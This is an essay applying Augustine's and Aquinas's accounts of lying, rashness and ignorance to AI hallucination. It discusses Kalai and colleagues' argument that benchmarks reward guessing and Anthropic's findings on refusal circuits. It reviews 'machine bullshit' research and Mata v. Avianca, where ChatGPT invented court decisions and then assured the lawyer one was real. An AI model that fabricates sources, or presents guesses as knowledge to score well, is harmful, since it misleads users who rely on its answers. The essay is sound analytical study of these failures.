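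Asking whether a statement was meant to deceive doesn't help with a liar who is alone with God. *How to lie to God* (Sorensen and Proops, 2024) argues that people can lie to an omniscient being, and that Kant came to agree. For most of his career Kant accepted Augustine's requirement that a lie be meant to deceive, but he later followed Aquinas in dropping it. According to the paper, he believed he had lied to God in his youth, largely because of his religious training, and he adopted policies to resist the habit. In old age he worried that his moral argument for God's existence, the only one he still accepted, might be a relapse into lying to God.

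Suppose a man kneels alone and recites a prayer saying that he is sorry for something he doesn't regret. He knows that God knows this. A defender of Augustine might say that he is deceiving himself, but he may be well aware that he isn't sorry. More plausibly, he is only reciting, and reciting words isn't always stating them. But if he means the words as a statement to God, it is hard to see why they wouldn't be a lie.

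Aquinas has the stronger position, though this depends on how we judge some unusual cases. If he is right, a machine could be lying even if nobody meant to deceive the user. But by Brower's argument about indirect assertion, a machine that did mean to deceive would be lying.

### Misleading without meaning to

An ordinary hallucination does not seem to involve an intention to deceive. To intend to deceive the passenger, the program would have to give the wrong time in order to make him believe it. But the procedure that produced the wrong time could equally have produced the right one, and his mistake does not advance anything else the program is doing. Augustine says that a person who speaks falsely in good faith does not wish to deceive but is himself deceived. That could describe a program that has the wrong time stored as if it were right, but not a program with no settled answer.

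Training complicates this a little. If the people who score a model's answers during post-training give higher marks to answers that convince them, and can't always tell which are false, training will favour whatever makes answers convincing, whether or not the answers are true. Some moths have wing spots that look like eyes. If birds tended to avoid moths with these spots, the spots are there partly because they mislead birds. It is reasonable to call this deception, though no moth has tried to give a bird a false opinion. *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study of robots used with older adults, notes that both biologists and philosophers distinguish intentional from unintentional deception. A confident tone could likewise mislead people regularly, and be there because it convinces them, without being an attempt to deceive anyone.

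The assistant that reassures customers about a faulty heater is different, because the company wants them to believe something false, whether or not the program can intend to deceive.

### The people behind the system

One view in the theological literature on AI is that computers have neither the intention nor the motive to lie, so when a computer deceives us, we should look for the hidden agent who benefits. This is sensible advice about a chatbot that praises its owner's products, but less helpful about the missed train. The passenger is stranded, the railway has lost a fare, and the developer may get a complaint. If nobody gained from the error, the obvious conclusion is that nobody was trying to deceive the passenger, and it would be odd to keep looking for a hidden agent.

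Benefit is an unreliable guide to whether someone meant to deceive. The eight types of lie that Aquinas takes over from Augustine include one that profits nobody and injures someone, and another told purely for the pleasure of lying. So a deceiver may gain nothing, at least in the ordinary sense. The owner of the hotel beside the station, meanwhile, gains by letting a room to the stranded passenger without having deceived anybody.

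The advice works better for a general feature of the system than for a single error. A company might gain nothing from any particular wrong answer but a good deal from a chatbot that always sounds confident, if people prefer using it. The false belief to ask about would then be that the chatbot knows what it is talking about. This resembles the second false belief in Augustine's account, which concerns the speaker's mind.

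*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* describes a similar distinction by the philosopher John Danaher. A robot might deceive people about the world outside it, for example by reporting an earthquake in Australia that never happened. Or it might signal a capacity or inner state that it lacks, which Danaher calls superficial state deception. A confident tone can suggest knowledge in this way, and a human voice can suggest a person.

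Natale, who has written a book about deception in the history of AI, discusses a case of the second sort, Google's Duplex, which makes phone calls in a human-sounding voice. He argues that commentators are wrong to focus on whether Duplex can pass as human, because AI involves deception even where nobody deliberately misrepresents anything. He thinks deception is as central to AI as its circuits and software. He may be right about the effects, but this broad sense of "deception" leaves out the intention to deceive, which is Aquinas's third falsity.

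A designer could also want people to respond to a machine as if it were alive without wanting them to believe it is. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* calls it "partial deception" when people know a robot is not alive but still hesitate to hurt it. They have no false opinion about the robot, so a designer who wanted only this response would not intend to deceive them in Aquinas's sense.

*Designing Ethical Social Robots* says that deception is intentional when the deceiver is aware that certain features will raise false expectations. This standard is fairly easy to apply. A company meets it if its own tests found that users trusted wrong answers more when the chatbot sounded certain, and it released the confident version anyway. But someone can be aware of an effect without aiming at it. A doctor who prescribes a drug knowing that it will make the patient drowsy is not usually trying to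 make him drowsy.

A stricter test is whether the designer's plan would have failed if nobody had formed the false belief. A fraudster who has a program telephone pensioners in their grandchildren's voices intends to deceive, because he gets no money from pensioners who know what is calling them. A developer who gives an audiobook program a pleasant human voice has succeeded even if every listener knows it is a machine. For a program that books restaurant tables, the test could give either answer, because its developer may have wanted the conversation to go smoothly or to stop restaurant staff from hanging up on a machine.

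The same test applies to a tone of certainty. Suppose a company compares two versions of a chatbot, one that warns users when it is unsure and one that doesn't, and releases the one without warnings. If its records show that it did so because users found the warnings tedious, the company was at most careless about the false beliefs that followed. If they show that the warnings made users check answers elsewhere, and that the company wanted them to stop checking even though it knew the answers were unreliable, it was relying on their unfounded trust. The chatbot would behave the same way in both cases, so the evidence has to come from the company's documents or staff. Outsiders rarely see the documents, though a court may be able to order a company to produce them.

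A company that doesn't intend to deceive may still be at fault. In his article on whether every lie is a mortal sin, Aquinas says that a lie can become mortal by accident, because of the harm that follows from it. His example is a man who lies publicly and is not put off by the scandal this will cause, though the scandal need not be his aim. Aquinas is discussing liars, but a similar judgement seems fair for a company that knows its chatbot will mislead people and doesn't care. Keeping quiet about a known error rate may also be a fault, though it falls short of deceiving. Aquinas allows people to hide the truth prudently, but he says so when discussing how to save someone from danger, and applying this to a company protecting its sales would be a stretch.

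If a designer gives a program a human voice so that callers will think a person is speaking, the designer may be lying. A person can lie with any kind of sign, so he could be using the voice to say something he knows is false. The same may be true of an organisation that presents its chatbot as a priest and means people to believe it. These would be lies about the machine. A wrong birthplace would still not be a lie about the poet unless the designer also meant to say something false about him.

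### Whether people say that a robot lies

Kneer tested how people apply the word "lie" to a robot. He recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid online task site. He analysed 333 of their responses, after excluding people who failed an attention or comprehension check, answered too quickly or were not native English speakers. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel, who was either an experienced employee or "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence". Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, and he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. In half of the versions she is in her office, and in the others she has just gone out, so Ken's statement is true without his knowing it.

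The table gives the share of participants who said that Ken lied and the share who said that he intended to deceive the guest. Kneer reports the figures for lying directly, but the figures for intention are calculated here from his statistical model.

| Version of the story | Ken lied | Ken intended to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Human, statement false | 92% | about 83% |
| Robot, statement false | 92% | about 85% |
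| Human, statement true | 75% | about 97% |
| Robot, statement true | 64% | about 78% |

Participants treated the robot much like the human. The gap between 75% and 64% was not statistically significant, though they were more willing to see an intention to deceive in the human when the statement was true. They also rated the two about equally blameworthy on a scale from 1 to 7, and blamed both less if the statement was true.

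The answers agree with Aquinas that a true statement can be a lie. Most people said that Ken lied even when what he said was true, though fewer than one in five said that he had actually deceived the guest in that case. Kneer also describes an older experiment with a similar result, in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay (1981) varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker intended to deceive. They tested all eight combinations, which are close to the eight rows of the table in the first section. The speaker's belief was the strongest predictor of whether people called something a lie, and the statement's falsity was the weakest.

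But the agreement is only partial. In the version with a human and a true statement, at least a fifth of the participants must have thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest but did not lie. Both Aquinas and Brower would say that he lied. When the statement was false, the share who said that Ken lied was, according to Kneer, about ten percentage points higher than the share who saw an intention to deceive. One of his reviewers suggested that participants who saw a lie without an intention to deceive had in mind an "indifferent lie", told by someone who doesn't care whether he deceives. If so, they were using the word "lie" as Aquinas does, although the story also gave Ken a reason to want the guest to believe him.

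Kneer called for replications with other stories and methods, but no direct replication seems to have appeared. The nearest successor, *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), by Andres Rosero and colleagues, addresses a different question. As Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports, 498 participants each read one of three stories based on Danaher's types of deception. In the third type, hidden state deception, a robot conceals a capacity or inner state it has, for example by filming people without appearing to. Participants rated this as the most deceptive and approved of it least. The researchers also asked whether other agents were involved in the robot's deception. Kneer had not asked this, though he worried that people who blame the robot may blame its user less than they should.

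Rosero told AIhub that studies of this kind give baseline findings, which experiments with actual or simulated robots could confirm or dispute. Kneer's study is also limited because he told participants what Ken thinks, so they did not have to decide whether a robot can think anything. Most people would readily say whether the fox in a fable lied to the crow, but their answers would only teach us about their concept of lying, not about real foxes.

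Kneer argues that it matters little whether robots have intentions in a philosopher's demanding sense, because ordinary ideas about minds determine how we judge robots and deal with them. This is a good reason to study those ideas, especially for anyone who wants to predict whom the public will blame. Surveys are also good evidence of what the English word "lie" means, and some evidence in the dispute between Augustine and Aquinas, since Augustine appealed to common usage when he set jokes aside. But they cannot show that a machine has an intention. Language Log's *AI deception?* (2024) criticised a news report that said AI models were getting better at lying "on purpose", because the phrase attributes intentions to chatbots without any serious discussion of whether they have them. Even if every reader of the report agreed with the phrase, that would not show that chatbots have intentions.

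Kneer's robot, Ken, also differs from a chatbot that hallucinates, because he thinks he knows where the manager is and says the opposite. A closer comparison would be a robot that had no idea where she was but told the guest, just as firmly, that she was out.

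## Fifth question: was a guess presented as knowledge?

A tourist asks a stranger the way to the station. The stranger doesn't know, but he points down a side street and says "second left" without hesitating. He hopes he is right, so he has not willed to say something false, and he has nothing to gain by misleading anyone. The tourist could still fairly complain on finding out that the stranger had guessed, even if the guess was right. This fault is not one of the three falsities, but Augustine and Aquinas both describe it, Aquinas in his treatment of witnesses rather than in his article on lying.

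### Taking the unknown for the known

In the third chapter of *On Lying*, Augustine distinguishes believing from opining. Someone who believes a thing, however firmly, may be aware that he doesn't know it, while someone who opines thinks he knows what he doesn't. Neither lies by saying what he holds, even if it is false. But Augustine says the speaker is at fault, even if the thing is true, when he believes what he ought not to believe or thinks he knows what he doesn't, "for he accounts an unknown thing for a known".

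The next chapter of *On Lying* calls this fault "the error of temerity", or rashness. A speaker commits it when he takes something false for true, counts the unknown as known, believes what he shouldn't, or speaks when there is no need. He isn't lying, though, as long as his only aim is for people to believe what he says.

Augustine's later handbook of doctrine, the *Enchiridion*, describes rashness more narrowly. In the English text in *Nicene and Post-Nicene Fathers, Vol. III*, a man may be open to a charge of rashness if he carelessly accepts what is false as true. On this wording only a false statement can be rash, so a chatbot that gave the poet's correct birthplace would not be rash. On the wording of *On Lying*, it could be. In the preceding chapter of the *Enchiridion*, Augustine points out that ignorance does not by itself lead to error, since the man who errs is the one who thinks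 he knows. He also counts it as error to hold what is certain as uncertain, so a person who refuses to commit himself to things he knows has erred too.

Augustine's rash man wrongly thinks he knows, whereas the stranger in the street and the student who answers "Sydney" in a firm voice know they are guessing. All three make a rash assertion, because they present as known what they do not know, without intending to say anything false. But Augustine also says a speaker owes it to his listener to have the thing in his mind in the way he puts it forward. The stranger and the student seem to fail in this, because they are bluffing when they present a guess as a certainty.

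A bluff may still be a lie. In Brower's terms, the stranger might be indirectly asserting that he knows the way, which he believes is false. Aquinas lets any kind of sign count as a word, so a confident tone could be enough if the speaker meant it to signify knowledge. Whether the bluff is a lie depends on what listeners expect. A student who writes "Sydney" in an exam hasn't lied about what she knows, since everyone involved knows that students guess. The stranger's bluff is closer to a lie, because people who ask the way assume that anyone who doesn't know will say so.

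### The witness who must give the doubtful as doubtful

Aquinas sets out the rule most clearly for witnesses in court. In Question 70 of the second half of the second part, in the Dominican translation published as *The Summa Theologica* (1947), he asks whether giving false evidence is always a mortal sin. One objection is that a witness may be mistaken about the facts. Aquinas replies that a witness should not affirm something uncertain "as though he knew it", but should put forward what is doubtful as doubtful (*dubium debet sub dubio proferre*) and what is certain as certain. This rule, like Augustine's account of error, covers both too much certainty and too little. A witness who clearly saw the defendant but says that he "might have" seen him also breaks it.

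Aquinas then allows for the weakness of human memory. If a witness considers the matter with due care (*cum debita sollicitudine*) and still feels certain of something false, he "does not sin mortally" by asserting it. Aquinas rules out mortal sin, which was the question, but does not say that the witness is free of all fault, though people sometimes summarise the passage as an excuse for honest mistakes. He reasons that the evidence is false by accident, contrary to what the witness intends.

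This passage does not excuse a witness who bluffs, because he has not judged himself certain, or one who feels certain but never stopped to think. The rule concerns sworn evidence that could take away someone's freedom, and Aquinas does not say how far it binds a stranger in the street. It seems reasonable to scale the care to the stakes, so that a pharmacist should not guess the way a pub quiz team can.

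The certainty Aquinas requires allows for some error. Two articles earlier, he says that in human affairs it is enough to have a probable certainty, which reaches the truth in most cases and misses it in a few. He is explaining why a court can convict on the word of two or three witnesses, but it would be odd to ask more certainty of one witness than of the court. In the same article, he says the evidence is no weaker if one witness doesn't remember a time or place and another gives it. Most of the tests that developers use to compare language models score admissions of ignorance much less generously.

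### Why a trained model guesses

In May 2025 the computer scientist Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew them. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. Given that condition, each date amounted to a claim to know, but the variation suggests that the model had no settled answer.

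Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain such answers in two steps, one for each phase of training. For pre-training, they compare writing true statements with the easier job of sorting true statements from false ones. Suppose somebody mixes true statements from the training text, half and half, with plausible errors picked at random. A language model can act as the sorter. If there are E possible errors, the sorter accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. It can go wrong in two ways:

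- It accepts an error. The model then gives that error a probability above 1/E, and will produce it about that often when it writes.
- It rejects a truth. The model then gives too little probability to something in the training text. Its probabilities have to add up to one, so the missing share has gone to other statements, and if there are far more errors than truths, most of it has gone to errors.

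Adding these up gives the paper's main inequality:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. For birthdays V/E is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that fall among statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because whenever there is a gap, the model could predict the text better by scaling its probabilities up or down.

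So a well-calibrated model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones must write false ones. A model with no information about someone's birthday is perfectly calibrated when it gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance. If it has to name a date, it will still be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are like this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings this year were of species she saw only once, the chance that her next bird will be a new species is roughly a fifth. In the same way, the share of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many facts the model has never seen. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. The guaranteed minimum is lower than 20%, because the formal result subtracts terms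 that shrink as the training text grows. It is about 19% minus δ with a billion training examples of this kind, and about 8% minus δ with a million.

The argument covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, but it covers invented books less well. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the earlier paper behind this result, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for pre-training to produce errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. Many false references must therefore have another cause. Kalai and colleagues list further causes of error, including mistakes in the training text, unusual questions, and models that are badly suited to a task. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 kept miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a sister model that wrote out the letters one by one got the right number.

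None of this makes guessing unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Their lower bound applies to models that only match the training text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and compares this with a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can agree with a computable standard of truth on every input. The two seem to differ mainly over whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. Augustine would not count it as one, since a person can be ignorant without being in error.

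After pre-training, developers could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right does better on average by guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

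OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A test score affects a model when developers choose between versions, or adjust their training, to raise it. Human raters in post-training may also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and language models used as graders sometimes mark fluent errors as correct.

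Kalai and colleagues describe models as always being in "test-taking" mode. In an exam, a guess deceives nobody and breaks no rule, because the examiner knows that students guess. Someone asking about a train or a drug dose does not expect a guess. If training has led a program to answer every question as though it were in an exam, its guesses in conversation become rash assertions, or the nearest thing to them that a program can produce.

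### A scoring rule for admitting ignorance

Kalai and colleagues propose that ordinary benchmarks should state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. To see what this rewards, let p be the probability that an answer is right. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than saying "I don't know" when this is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and adding pt to both sides leaves p > t. So with this penalty, answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right is higher than the target.

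For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The paper prints 2, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile from about 67% confidence. The table compares average scores under this rule with those under ordinary grading.

| Chance that the answer is right | Ordinary grading | Rule with t = 0.75 | Better to answer under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a guessed birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 | No |
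| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | No |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | No difference |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | Yes |

Under ordinary grading, even guessing the birthday raises the expected score. AA-Omniscience, where a wrong answer cancels a right one, corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. Several school examinations have used such penalties, including India's JEE and formerly the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the target and that the best-known benchmarks should adopt it, so that training a model to admit ignorance no longer puts its developer at a disadvantage.

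The rule resembles Aquinas's rule for witnesses, with two differences. It sets a single confidence threshold, whereas a witness can express many degrees of doubt. And an answer given under a stated target of 75% claims only a better than three in four chance of being right, not knowledge, so a model that answers at 80% confidence and turns out to be wrong has not been rash. Kalai and colleagues also see that "I don't know" is rarely the only alternative to a precise answer. If a model were sure only of the season of the birthday, "Sometime in autumn" would be a better reply than "September 30". Similarly, a careful witness who is unsure of a car's colour says only that it was dark.

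### Whether models follow the rule

A model that can say "I don't know" may still say it at the wrong times. Dongsun Moon, an independent researcher, tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026). He gave 1,000 short factual questions to twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stated the scoring rule with different targets. He used a newer wording of the rule, in which an abstention earns t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. The two wordings are equivalent, because answering still raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t.

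With a target of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. Raising the target from 50% to 90% should have made them more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. One version made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at a low target and answering the same question at a higher one.

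Moon also removed the need for self-knowledge. He showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where a model that followed the rule would score 1 and a model that ignored the target would score 0, they scored 0.037. So besides judging their own certainty badly, the models failed to compare the probability with the target, even when they were given both.

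These are small models, and larger ones do better. According to Moon, when Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on four leading models, all four abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% they still scored lower than a program that never answered. Moon's results are also a reason to be wary of high abstention rates, because a witness who says "I'm not sure" to nearly every question, since the lawyer mentioned that he could, has not given the doubtful as doubtful.

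Researchers have tried to fix this in several ways. *I-CALM* (2026) changed the payoffs described in the prompt without changing the model, and Moon reports that the reward for abstaining made much more difference than the penalty for errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method that is meant to let users set the target directly. Moon himself trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four stated targets. It answered less often as the target rose, but it failed a test that he had fixed in advance.

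He had more success with a program outside the model that withheld an answer if the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right fell below the target. Raising the target could therefore never produce more answers. But the estimates had to be corrected using questions with known answers, and corrections made on one set of trivia questions worked less well on another. With these carried-over corrections and a target of 75%, the program did worse than simply adding the line about abstaining.

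Post-training may also make a model worse at judging its own reliability. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. In Moon's small models, overconfidence on such questions rose by about nine percentage points after a stage of training on people's preferences.

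### A misplaced sense of familiarity

Incentives explain why a program would guess, but some hallucinations seem to have a different cause, closer to Augustine's man who thinks he knows. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company was then selling. They traced how patterns of activity inside the model, which they call features, influence one another as it produces an answer.

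In its research on hallucination, Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer by default, a result it described as counter-intuitive. Features that favour refusal are active unless something suppresses them. When a question names somebody well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the refusal, and the model answers. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, Claude declined to answer. When they switched on the features for a known answer, Claude fairly consistently replied that Batkin played chess.

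The same thing can happen without any intervention. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the known-entity circuits sometimes override the refusal incorrectly. A name may have appeared often enough in the training text to seem familiar, although the model has learned little else about the person. The model then has to complete an answer it should not have started. Similarly, a man at a party might mistake recognising a face for knowing the person, ask "How is your wife?", and only then realise that he has no idea who this is.

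This is good but limited evidence that some hallucinations come from counting the unknown as known. The intervention shows that the features affect the answer and do not merely accompany it. But the evidence comes from one small model, since replaced, and Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The finding does not contradict Kalai and colleagues, because developers can train a model to decline by default and still leave it with a faulty signal for when to stop declining.

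The cause of the error changes the comparison with human speakers. A program that produces a birthday because any date is better than a blank is like the bluffing student, while one that does so because the name set off the wrong signal is more like Augustine's opiner, or the witness whose memory has failed. The user sees the same confident date in both cases.

### Is it bullshit?

Some philosophers think that lying and honest error are both the wrong models of hallucination. Harry Frankfurt, in his essay *On Bullshit*, argued that a liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't. Frankfurt's example is a speaker on the Fourth of July who goes on about the divine guidance of the Founding Fathers. The speaker wants his audience to think of him as a patriot. He isn't trying to give them false beliefs about American history, and he doesn't care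 whether what he says is true.

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They reject the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the program has misperceived something, when the same process produces its true and false sentences. The paper distinguishes soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the program has no concern for truth and its designers built it to produce text that looks like truth-telling. They suggest more tentatively that it may be hard bullshit, if the program's design gives it something like an intention to seem concerned with the truth.

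Their account agrees with *On Lying* that if the fault lies in how the speaker relates to the truth, a correct answer can have it as much as a false one. That is an advantage over any definition of hallucination based only on the output.

The argument for soft bullshit is less convincing than it first appears, because "no concern for the truth" can mean either caring about nothing or producing output that doesn't depend on the truth. A kitchen scale cares about nothing, but its reading depends closely on the flour's weight. The Fourth of July speaker's words don't depend on history at all. If the sceptics about machine minds are right, language models are like the scale in caring about nothing. The evidence is mixed on whether their output is also independent of the truth, like the speaker's. Post-training that rewards correct answers makes it depend more on the truth, as does a refusal mechanism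 that responds to unfamiliar names. Tests that reward guessing and raters who prefer confidence make it depend less.

Sarah Fisher reached a similar view in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, also published in 2024. She argues that language models can bullshit, meaning they can answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that suitable guardrails can prevent this. She concludes that the verdict depends on how a particular system works, which seems right.

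In *Machine Bullshit*, published in July 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried to measure the dependence. They estimate how probable a model takes a claim to be, record whether it makes the claim to a user, and calculate the correlation between the two over many cases. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of this correlation. Suppose customers ask a shopping assistant whether a product has some feature. If it says yes whenever its internal estimate is high and no whenever it is low, the correlation is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. If it systematically says the opposite, the correlation is close to −1 and the index is also close to 0. The index approaches 1 only when the answers have little to do with the estimates. This translates Frankfurt's account well, since he holds that the honest speaker and the liar both keep track of the truth.

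They found that training on human feedback raised the index considerably, and that asking a model to reason step by step increased some forms of bullshit, including empty rhetoric and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In political questions the most common form was the weasel word, a phrase vague enough to commit the speaker to nothing. Weasel words don't follow Aquinas's rule, though they can look as if they do, because a witness who hedges everything equally doesn't tell the court which parts he doubts.

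The index would miss Augustine's rash man, however. Someone who thinks he knows the birthday and states it is saying what he believes, so his index would be zero however poor his grounds. The same goes for a model whose claim matches an internal estimate that is far too confident. The index detects a gap between estimate and claim, but in a rash assertion the gap may be between the evidence and the estimate.

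### Where indifference belongs

Indifference to truth is not a kind of formal falsity, although a hostile reader of Aquinas might argue that a man who is willing to say a thing whether or not it is false is, in a way, willing to say something false. The Fourth of July speaker does not will the falsehood, since he would be just as happy if every word were true. Any falsity in his speech is accidental, as in an honest mistake.

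The indifferent speaker does not have the mistaken witness's excuse, though. Aquinas says that a careful witness who gives false evidence does so contrary to his intention, because he was trying to tell the truth. The indifferent speaker was not trying to tell the truth, so his false statement does not go against his intention. He also hasn't taken due care, which would have meant finding out whether his claim was true. For both reasons he seems to belong with the rash, at the worse end. This is an inference from Aquinas, who does not discuss such a speaker in either passage.

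Rashness is not a fourth falsity, because the three falsities are ways a statement can be false, and a rash assertion may be false in none of them, as when the stranger happens to point towards the station. The speaker's fault is that his grounds are weak and he presents them as better than they are. Soft bullshit fits this description quite well. Hard bullshit, in which the speaker tries to hide his indifference to the truth, comes closer to lying, since a person who pretends to care about the truth signifies something about himself that he knows is false.

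### Whose rashness is it?

All this assumes a speaker who can be rash, and Augustine would say that a machine can't be. In a later chapter of *The Enchiridion* he argues against the Academics, ancient sceptics who hoped to avoid error by never assenting to anything. He replies that their error proves they are alive, since "one who is not alive cannot err". He holds that ignorance, like knowledge, belongs only to the living. Aquinas similarly distinguishes ignorance, the lack of knowledge that one has a natural aptitude for, from the mere absence of knowledge. On either view, a chatbot that invents a birthday isn't ignorant of the date and can't be careless about it.

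Someone who accepts functional counterparts of belief could call the program rash in a functional sense when its answer is more confident than its information supports. That description helps engineers see what to fix, but it doesn't identify anyone to blame. For Aquinas, a person gives or fails to give due care, and ignorance is partly voluntary when it comes from neglecting to learn what one ought to know. A machine without a will can't be negligent in this sense, so the question of blame concerns the people who could have taken care.

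The developers did not assert that the poet was born in Leeds, but they may have been rash about the machine. A company that sells a program as a source of answers without finding out how often it guesses has treated something unknown as known. If it has found out and still presents every answer in the same assured tone, it resembles the bluffer more than the man with a poor memory. The usual notice that the chatbot can make mistakes helps only a little, because it applies equally to every answer, and Aquinas's witness has to say which parts of his evidence are doubtful.

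Benchmark designers are further from the individual answer, and it would be harsh to call them rash for grading as schools have long graded. They had less excuse after 2025, since Kalai and colleagues had shown that such grading rewards guessing. But no single designer can do much alone, which is why Kalai and colleagues call for a change across the field rather than one more test for hallucinations.

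Users can be rash in the ordinary sense. A man who copies the birthday into a biography without checking it asserts it himself and treats it as known. How much care he owed depends on what he could reasonably have expected of the program and on the consequences of a mistake. Someone who had never heard that chatbots invent things would have a better excuse than a professional researcher.

Aquinas allows one more response, which doesn't require anyone to be at fault. In his article on rejecting witnesses, he says that a court may turn away evidence from people who have done nothing wrong, such as children, to guard against false evidence rather than to punish them. Someone who looks up a date in a register instead of relying on a chatbot is taking the same kind of precaution and isn't blaming the chatbot.

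## Four cases judged from start to finish

The five questions are harder to separate in a real dispute, where a machine and several people may each have said something false at different times. One of the best-documented examples began with a metal serving cart.

### Mata v. Avianca: the chatbot's invented decisions

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, turned to ChatGPT for court decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. Judge Castel (2023) quotes his requests in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. Schwartz first told the program to "argue" that the time limit had been paused, and it replied with general remarks and no cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and "the chatbot complied by making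 them up".

One of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into Anish Varghese's claim over a flight he wasn't allowed to board. Its docket number and page reference belong to two other cases. The clerk of the appeals court that supposedly decided it confirmed that no such ruling exists.

If ChatGPT states nothing, these pages were false only in the way that gall is false honey, by resemblance. If it does state things, they were materially false. Schwartz first asked for advocacy, which people expect to be one-sided, but a request for case law is a request for facts.

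There is little sign that the program spoke against its own mind. The closest thing to a neutral test came when Schwartz later asked whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. This agrees with its first answer, as we would expect if the program had no contrary belief to hide. But the evidence is weak, because if he asked in the same conversation, the earlier text would have made another yes more likely. There is also no sign that anyone intended to deceive him. That leaves a rash assertion, or the closest thing to one that a program can produce. This verdict would be wrong if a record showed that the program had worked out that the decision did not exist and supplied it anyway.

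### The first filing, and ignorance that excuses

On 1 March 2023 the invented decisions went to the court in a document that Schwartz had written. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz could not practise there, and declared under penalty of perjury that the contents were true. LoDuca had read the document for style but had not looked at any of the cases. The doubt about machines no longer matters here, because people were making the statements, and what they told the court was materially false.

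Schwartz testified that he had thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases". LoDuca said he had relied on a colleague of more than 25 years. If both told the truth, neither willed to state a falsehood about the cases, so neither lied about them. Whether they were at fault depends on why they didn't know the cases were fabricated.

In *Whether ignorance causes involuntariness* (Aquinas.cc, Latin and English), Aquinas sorts ignorance by its relation to the will. An archer who has taken proper care may still kill someone he didn't know was coming along the road. He kills involuntarily, because he wasn't bound to know and wouldn't have shot if he had known. Ignorance can also be voluntary. A person may prefer not to find out, so that he has an excuse or can carry on undisturbed, which Aquinas calls affected ignorance, or he may neglect to learn what he can and ought to know. In neither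 case is the act simply involuntary. Finally, a man may kill an enemy he has mistaken for a stag, when he would gladly have killed him anyway. His ignorance doesn't excuse him, because it didn't cause him to act against his will.

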